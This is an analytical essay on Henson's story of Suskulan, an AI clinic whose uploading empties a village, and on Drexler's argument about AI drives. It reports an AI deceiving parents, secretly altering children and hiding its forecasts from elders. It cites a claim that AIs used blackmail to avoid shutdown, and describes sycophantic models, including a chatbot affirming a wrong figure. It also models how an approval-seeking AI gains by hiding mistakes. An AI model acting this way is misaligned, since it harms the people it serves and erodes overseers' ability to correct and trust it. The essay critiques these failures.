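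He is less careful about the interface. When Zaba asks to take it home, he thinks "There is nothing so addictive" and lets her have it. He warns her only that it won't reach as far as her garden.

Zaba now knows more than the adults, but she has been told not to show off her knowledge in front of them, and Suskulan helps her build temporary inhibitions into her own mind so that she doesn't. The inhibitions don't stop her telling the other children, who are fascinated. Some get their mothers to take them to the clinic for "belly pain", and others slip away for an hour. Suskulan repairs people cell by cell, so he must know the pain is fake, and he has already told Zaba that he will give the others interfaces if they want them. He therefore knowingly puts machines into the brains of children as young as five while some of their mothers think he is treating a stomach ache.

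He misleads parents in smaller ways as well. On the first visit he tells Zaba's mother and father that her spirit will be back in her body the next day, but it goes into the fog copy on the table while her body stays cold underground for another week. This is a kind lie, and it would matter little on its own. It is harder to excuse Suskulan for sending the genomes of everyone in the village out over the network, since a five-year-old who touches a sticky patch has not meaningfully agreed to that.

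One village farther north does better. Its elders suspected that the seed was beyond their understanding and asked a ten-year-old who was good with computers to find out what it did. Lothar and Mabo had to set up more bandwidth for him and spend several days going through the project with him and the elders. The elders then insisted on paying with the village's most valuable possession, a museum-quality work of art. All this put the team behind schedule, and Lothar calls it "awful" and hopes not to meet another village like it. Even there, the boy worked out more than he told the elders.

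I think this episode is the most damaging evidence in the story against the people who run the project. It shows that villagers can understand enough to bargain if someone gives them a few days, and that the planters see those days as a nuisance. In their defence, each day of delay makes sick people in the next village wait longer, and some of them will die.

### Rothblatt's principle of consent

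Readers could judge all this by a standard Rothblatt proposes a few pages earlier in the journal. She argues that the golden rule is too weak because it lets people act on a mistaken idea of what others would want. Her Principle of Consent requires people to first get the agreement of anyone their action is reasonably likely to affect. If the action will affect many people, they can agree through a representative democratic process. If it is unclear whether it will affect anyone, a group of experts should give an opinion. The principle applies even if the person acting believes the effect will be good.

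Suskulan fails this test when he teaches Zaba. He says this will change everyone in the village, so the principle requires him to ask them, or at least their elders. He could easily have asked the elders, because they come to see him a few days after Zaba goes home, wanting to know how to stop anyone else being shot. Rothblatt writes that anyone who has time to affect a person generally has time to ask, and Suskulan thinks so fast that a short pause in conversation is very long for him.

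Suskulan has one good defence. The villagers would have to understand uploading to agree to it, and he says they can't understand it without learning things that would already change them. Zaba has to take the first step before she can know what she is agreeing to. Rothblatt partly allows for this. She accepts that people often cannot know the consequences of what they consent to, and adds a Principle of Equilibria as a partial safeguard, under which an action should minimise harm and preferably leave everyone affected more satisfied. Suskulan easily meets that standard. But the most important question was whether the villagers wanted to live in a place where everybody might leave. They didn't need to understand nanocomputers to answer it, and Suskulan could have asked them in Tamari.

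Her third principle, Assurance, is that someone independent should monitor and enforce the terms of any consent where possible. The villagers' main protection is that they can return to physical life, but they depend on Suskulan for that. He maintains the houses, runs the world they live in and promises to deal with the leopard. The reports on his conduct also come from him. If an upgrade from home stopped the villagers from returning, the elders could complain only to him.

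Rothblatt's example of good practice is a code of sexual conduct at Antioch College, which requires a person to ask again at every stage from a kiss onwards. The code protects people from having their consent to one stage treated as consent to the next. It works less well when each stage changes what the person wants. A child who has had an interface for a month may sincerely agree to things that the child would have refused before getting it, or that the child's parents would have refused.

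### Is the empty village a good outcome?

The case for calling the outcome good starts with what would have happened otherwise. K'rekou was in constant pain and wasting away, Zaba was dying, and drought or flood might have killed the rest. Instead, nearly everyone is alive and in good health. They can return whenever they like to houses that Suskulan keeps weatherproof and swept. Zaba has lived in both worlds, and after going back to see the remaining families, she chooses the spirit world again. When Suskulan gathers the elders, they still make decisions about the village's property and laugh together about the leopard. Their move can also be compared to leaving a poor village for a city, which few people would call dying.

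This reading assumes that an uploaded person is the same person and is really alive. Henson tries to make the first assumption easy to accept by having Zaba's mind pass gradually from brain to machine and back. He writes that her consciousness is continuous, so there is no moment at which a copy replaces her. That is more reassuring than scanning a dead brain, although an author can declare his character's consciousness continuous without showing how it could be. Rothblatt agrees with Henson that an uploaded person is alive. She defines life as anything that processes information by its own rules, shares it by consent and uses it to make the world better, whether it is made of cells or software, and she gives all such beings a right to life.

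She even offers a formula for ranking them, V = A × C × T. A is the power of ten of the decisions a being can make per second, which is 16 for a human. C is the percentage of the time it shares information by consent, and T is the percentage of the time it spends improving the world. With her illustrative guesses of C = 50 and T = 10, a person scores

16 × 50 × 10 = 8,000.

A villager whose mind runs ten times faster has A = 17 and scores 8,500. If that villager retires to a palace full of simulated servants and T falls to 5, the score drops to 4,250. The numbers are arbitrary, but they illustrate her view that uploading itself hardly matters compared with what people do afterwards. She also argues, following Spinoza, that real pleasure comes from new achievement, so the elders in their palaces would probably disappoint her.

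The dozens of simulated companions should also worry Henson, because they supply the same unearned attention that he blamed for drawing people into cults, at no cost and for as long as anyone likes. In 1991 he asked whether people could resist moving into an artificial world, and in the story they can't. He gives no verdict at the end, and the last scene is gentle and a little comic.

The freedom to return is weaker evidence than it looks. The elder who asks about the leopard talks about going back to visit, and the animal keeps the village as its home for life, so apparently nobody comes back to stay. That could mean that those who left are content or that they can no longer do without the spirit world. Leaving also gets easier for each family as others go, because a farming village needs people to share the work and families for its children to marry into. Marriage matters to Zaba's parents,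 who worried that her wound had lowered her value as a bride. By the end, the last family is choosing between the spirit world and a village that everyone else has left. Its decision to go does not show that it would have voted in 2043 for the village to empty.

The change extends beyond one village. Henson writes that physical people become rare in a wave moving south along the route the planters took. If hundreds of different peoples had each discussed it and decided for themselves, some would probably have held out, and the pattern would be patchier. A defender could answer that mobile phones also spread as fast as the masts went up, because almost everyone wanted one. But phone companies told people what they were selling, whereas the Tamberma heard about medicine and spirits. *Health beyond the carbon barrier* (Farman, 2019) describes the transhumanist search for immortality as the project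 of a particular culture, which hopes that digital technology will dissolve the boundaries between mind, life and nonlife. In the story, the Tamberma receive that culture's idea of a good future in the terms of their own religion.

The outcome may well be good for most of the people in the story, but the way it came about was wrong. Suskulan saw where things were heading in 2043, when the elders could have discussed it and perhaps kept some families in the fields. He didn't raise it with them then, and when he consulted them three years later, it was about a leopard.

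## What has Henson said about AI, and would the clinic's motives make an AI safe?

Suskulan wants people and other clinics to think well of him. Henson returned to that design choice 18 years later, in a post of 21 November 2025 titled *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Henson, 2025). In it he forwarded an essay of the same name by Eric Drexler to extropy-chat, the successor to the extropians' list, and to Extropolis, a Google group. Above the essay he wrote that he had built some human motives into the clinic's AI, chiefly this wish for approval. "It seemed like a good idea," he added. "Any thoughts on how it could go wrong?"

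### Why Drexler thinks AI systems lack drives

Drexler argues that selection shapes AI systems differently from animals. Evolution works on whole organisms, and an animal that dies young leaves no descendants, so animals' abilities all evolved to help them survive and reproduce. In AI development, engineers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it makes fewer errors on a task, and they keep the designs and methods that produce useful systems. A model doesn't have to keep itself running to succeed at this. Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task and otherwise has no goals of its own.

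Drexler uses this against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known argument that almost any final goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself and gather resources, because it can't reach the goal if it is switched off or lacks resources. Drexler accepts the logic, but points out that it only applies to a system that pursues a final goal.

Language models are a harder case because they learn from text by people who want to live and get ahead, and they can reproduce that behaviour when the context prompts it. Drexler thinks engineers can change such learned patterns more easily than a drive on which everything else depends. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry similarly distinguishes the fixed drives of evolved creatures from the narrow targets of programs, and writes that a language model will just sit there when nobody is asking it anything. That is less reassuring about an agent that works on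 a task for days and takes thousands of steps that nobody specifically requested.

John Clark replied to Henson the next day. He was surprised that Drexler still held this view when AIs had already used blackmail to avoid being turned off. He argued that any system that can do things must have at least temporary goals, and that an intelligent one will realise it can't achieve them while it is off. Drexler's essay does allow for self-preserving behaviour, and lists imitation of people and some kinds of training among its possible causes. The cause may not matter to the person being blackmailed, but it matters to the engineers who have to fix the system. Brent Allsop thought that a sufficiently intelligent computer could work out by logic alone that existing is better than not existing. Neither Clark nor Allsop addressed the question about approval.

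Drexler revised the essay in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026). There he says that his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, whereas he only has to show that some capable designs stay under control. His logic is right, but a safe design is not much help if somebody also builds a dangerous one.

Suskulan, by contrast, is one continuous individual with a name, a personality and something he wants, all of which his designers gave him. Drexler agrees that engineers could build such a system but sees no need for it. He would have some systems draft plans, people choose between them, other systems carry out the chosen plan with limited authority and resources, and others report on the results. Under that arrangement, the village elders would have received the forecast of where Zaba's lessons would lead and decided what to do. Suskulan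 instead makes the forecast during a pause in conversation and keeps it to himself.

### How seeking approval could go wrong

In the essay that Henson forwarded, Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, because people keep the ones they find useful and pleasing. His main worry is that AI will become very good at "pleasing humans" while weakening their judgment and their control over their own lives. He points to social media algorithms, which did what companies selected them to do and still produced addiction and polarisation. If he is right, commercial pressure is already pushing AI towards the motive that Henson deliberately gave Suskulan.

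Flattery is the most obvious danger, and researchers have measured it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Those who dealt with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, so an AI that wanted their good opinion would have a reason to keep flattering them.

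Henson's posts contain a possible example. On 29 May 2026, Henson (2026) posted an exchange in which he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to check his calculations about Tabby's Star. The star dims irregularly, by up to 22%, and Henson thinks alien data centres may be passing in front of it, though most astronomers favour dust as the explanation. Henson had calculated that the largest object has 409 times the area of the Earth. Claude got about 6,500 times, but told him, "Your number is right and mine was wrong."

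In fact, Claude's first answer was better. The star's radius is about 1.1 million km, so its disc covers 3.8 trillion km², and blocking 22% of that takes about 835 billion km². That is roughly 6,550 times the area of the Earth's disc, or 1,637 times the Earth's whole surface. Henson's 409 is a quarter of 1,637, the result you would get by using the star's radius in the formula instead of its diameter.

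Claude's one objection, that dust at that distance would be as cold as the 65 K (−208 °C) in Henson's calculation, was also wrong. With the 105 watts of starlight per square metre that Henson uses, a dust grain would settle at about 147 K. Henson's only comment was that Claude must have trained on the extropians' list, because it had mentioned him by name. Claude confirmed a wrong number and praised Henson for it, but one exchange can't show whether it was flattering him or being careless.

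He was more suspicious in May 2023, when he asked GPT-4 for the date machines would take over the world. *On Large-language models* (BillK, 2023) quotes a message in which Henson noted that GPT-4 quibbled over the timing but did not deny that it would happen. He called the last sentence of its reply "pure soothing PR".

An AI that cares about its reputation also has a reason to hide bad news. Suppose it loses 10 points of approval if it admits a mistake and 50 if it is caught hiding one. It then keeps more approval on average by hiding the mistake whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10/50, or 20%. The villagers would rarely catch Suskulan, because nearly everything they know about the clinic comes from him.

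He can also change the people who judge him. He writes memories into Zaba's brain and gives the children an interface he considers addictive. If they think well of him afterwards, their opinion is weaker evidence about his conduct than it would have been before. This can happen without his planning it. If his makers keep whichever methods earn the most approval, they will favor methods that make people easier to please.

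The other clinics might seem to be a useful check, since they don't depend on Suskulan for their health. But there are almost a million of them, presumably with much the same design, and they want each other's good opinion too. Suppose each clinic takes a share *w* of its standards from the other clinics and the rest from what people want, while some bias they all have in common adds an error *b* each round. The clinics' standards then settle at a distance of

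*b* / (1 − *w*)

from what people want. If half of a clinic's standards come from other clinics, the final error is twice the bias. At 99%, it is a hundred times the bias. Henson had blamed a similar loop for what happened to the Peoples Temple.

There is still a good case for making an AI want people's approval. That wish gives the AI a reason to stop when people object. It also lets villagers correct mistakes the designers didn't foresee, which matters because designers can't write down everything a village wants. The wish doesn't have to lead to flattery, since Suskulan warns Zaba that she may not like what learning will do to her.

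Henson relied on Suskulan's "unhuman limits" as well as on approval. A strict rule against deceiving patients or changing what they want would prevent most of these failures. But Suskulan misleads Zaba's parents, so his limits evidently allow some deception. Fixed rules also cover only what their writers foresaw.

The desire for approval alone would therefore not make an AI safe. It works best when the people who give approval know what the AI has done and the AI has not altered their judgment. Much of the approval Suskulan gets fails one or both of these conditions. Human doctors also want approval, and this probably does most of their patients good, but doctors can't edit their patients' brains.

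### Having human motives or serving human values

Henson gave his AI a motive that evolution gave people. AI designers could also use evolutionary psychology to teach an AI what evolution has led people to value. The AI could then serve those values without having the same wants itself, just as a doctor can understand hunger and treat a starving patient without being hungry.

The difference is clearest with survival. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive. An AI with a copy of that desire might resist being switched off, as Clark expects. An AI that only served people's desire to live would protect them and let them switch it off. Evolution is very unlikely to produce a creature that selfless, because its genes would lose out to those of creatures that looked after themselves, but engineers are not selecting for genes. Suskulan is somewhere between these two kinds of AI. He looks after the villagers,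 but he also wants something for himself, so his own interests are involved when the truth would disappoint them.

Serving evolved values also has problems, because people's values conflict and some are ugly. If Henson's theory of war is right, people inherit a tendency to believe the worst of their neighbours when food is running out, and an AI that served that tendency would help them attack. Designers could restrict the AI to values that nearly everyone shares, but then it would have no guidance on the questions people fight about.

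Evolution didn't give people a view on uploading either. An AI in Suskulan's position would have to work out how people's old attachments to family and home apply to a choice none of their ancestors faced. It might conclude that the villagers should all move together or stay where they are.

### Fast minds and the speed of light

Henson's most detailed predictions are about what people will do after uploading. In January 2024 he wrote on extropy-chat that he suspected people would prefer the uploaded state but save their bodies. Another member, Jason Resch, remarked that the outside world would become incredibly slow for minds running a million times faster. Henson replied on 18 January in *Upload/Download* (Henson, 2024) by reposting his article *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* (Henson, 2012).

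In it he argues that uploaded people would speed up their thinking and would then have to live close together. He puts the brain's equivalent clock rate at about 200 cycles per second. A computer chip running at 200 million is not fast, so a millionfold speed-up is modest for hardware. He thinks people would do it because intelligence is sexually attractive and part of being smart is thinking faster than the person you are trying to impress. Everyone would have to keep speeding up to stay competitive.

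Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. For a mind running a million times faster than a human one, that would feel like 15 days, and a reply would take a month. Henson gives two months in his article. He makes a larger error with the far side of the Earth's orbit, where he says a reply would take 2,169 subjective years. Light can cross the orbit and come back in about 2,000 seconds, which would feel like 63 years. The error matters because he thought two thousand years was a long response time for a single political community. Sixty-three years is still very slow, but it is much less of an obstacle for people who don't age.

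The case for small communities does not depend on those figures. Henson assumes that people will put up with a two-second pause on the telephone. At a millionfold speed-up that becomes two millionths of a second, in which light can travel 300 metres and back. He therefore imagines a community as a sphere 300 metres across, sunk in the deep ocean for cooling. Its surface is about 283,000 square metres, and a single layer of coffee-cup-sized computers, 100 to the square metre, would hold 28 million people. With a speed-up of *S*, the sphere's width shrinks in proportion to *S* and its surface to *S* squared, so the population is about

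28 million × (1,000,000 / *S*)².

A community running at 100,000 times normal speed could have 2.8 billion residents, but one running at 100 million times normal speed could have only 2,800. Henson called this a "physics-enforced oligarchy".

Cooling restricts the population as much as signal delay does. If computers filled the sphere instead of covering its surface, the sphere would hold about 14 billion people. At Henson's figure of 20 kilowatts per person, they would need about 280 terawatts, more than ten times what humanity uses now.

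Readers of the 2012 article suggested that fast minds could manage a thousand projects at once while they waited, or become more patient. Tim Freeman agreed that communities might stay small, but thought they would keep founding new ones until the universe was full of computers run by "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms".

Henson himself later had doubts about the millionfold speed-up. On 7 September 2024 he wrote that if the objects at Tabby's Star are data centres, whoever runs them seems to tolerate a delay of about 1.5 seconds. They would then be thinking at close to human speed, and he would be wrong, at least in that case. Zaiboc (2024), in *ETs/Aliens*, replied that such a data centre could contain many small, fast clusters that rarely communicate with each other. This is a good reply, because the width of the whole structure does not show how fast the minds in one part of it run.

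In November, Henson (2024) wrote in *Will Advanced Civilizations Ever Build Dyson Spheres?* that the 1.5-second delay was based on a square about 450,000 km on a side. Correcting the area makes the side about 914,000 km and the delay three seconds. Another extropy-chat post, *Tabby's star*, describes an object seven times as wide as Jupiter, which is close to the corrected size, and suggests that its builders accepted slow signals so they could run their computers cold.

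Henson does not apply his theory of war to uploads or AIs in any of these posts. He comes closest in a follow-up sent 20 minutes after he reposted the article in January 2024. He hoped that aliens had not caused the dimming, "because we don't need the competition". If aliens did cause it, he wrote, they got through their own singularity thousands of years ago, so perhaps humans could too. But he added that the objects might belong to AIs, and that even the simulations of the species that built them might be extinct.
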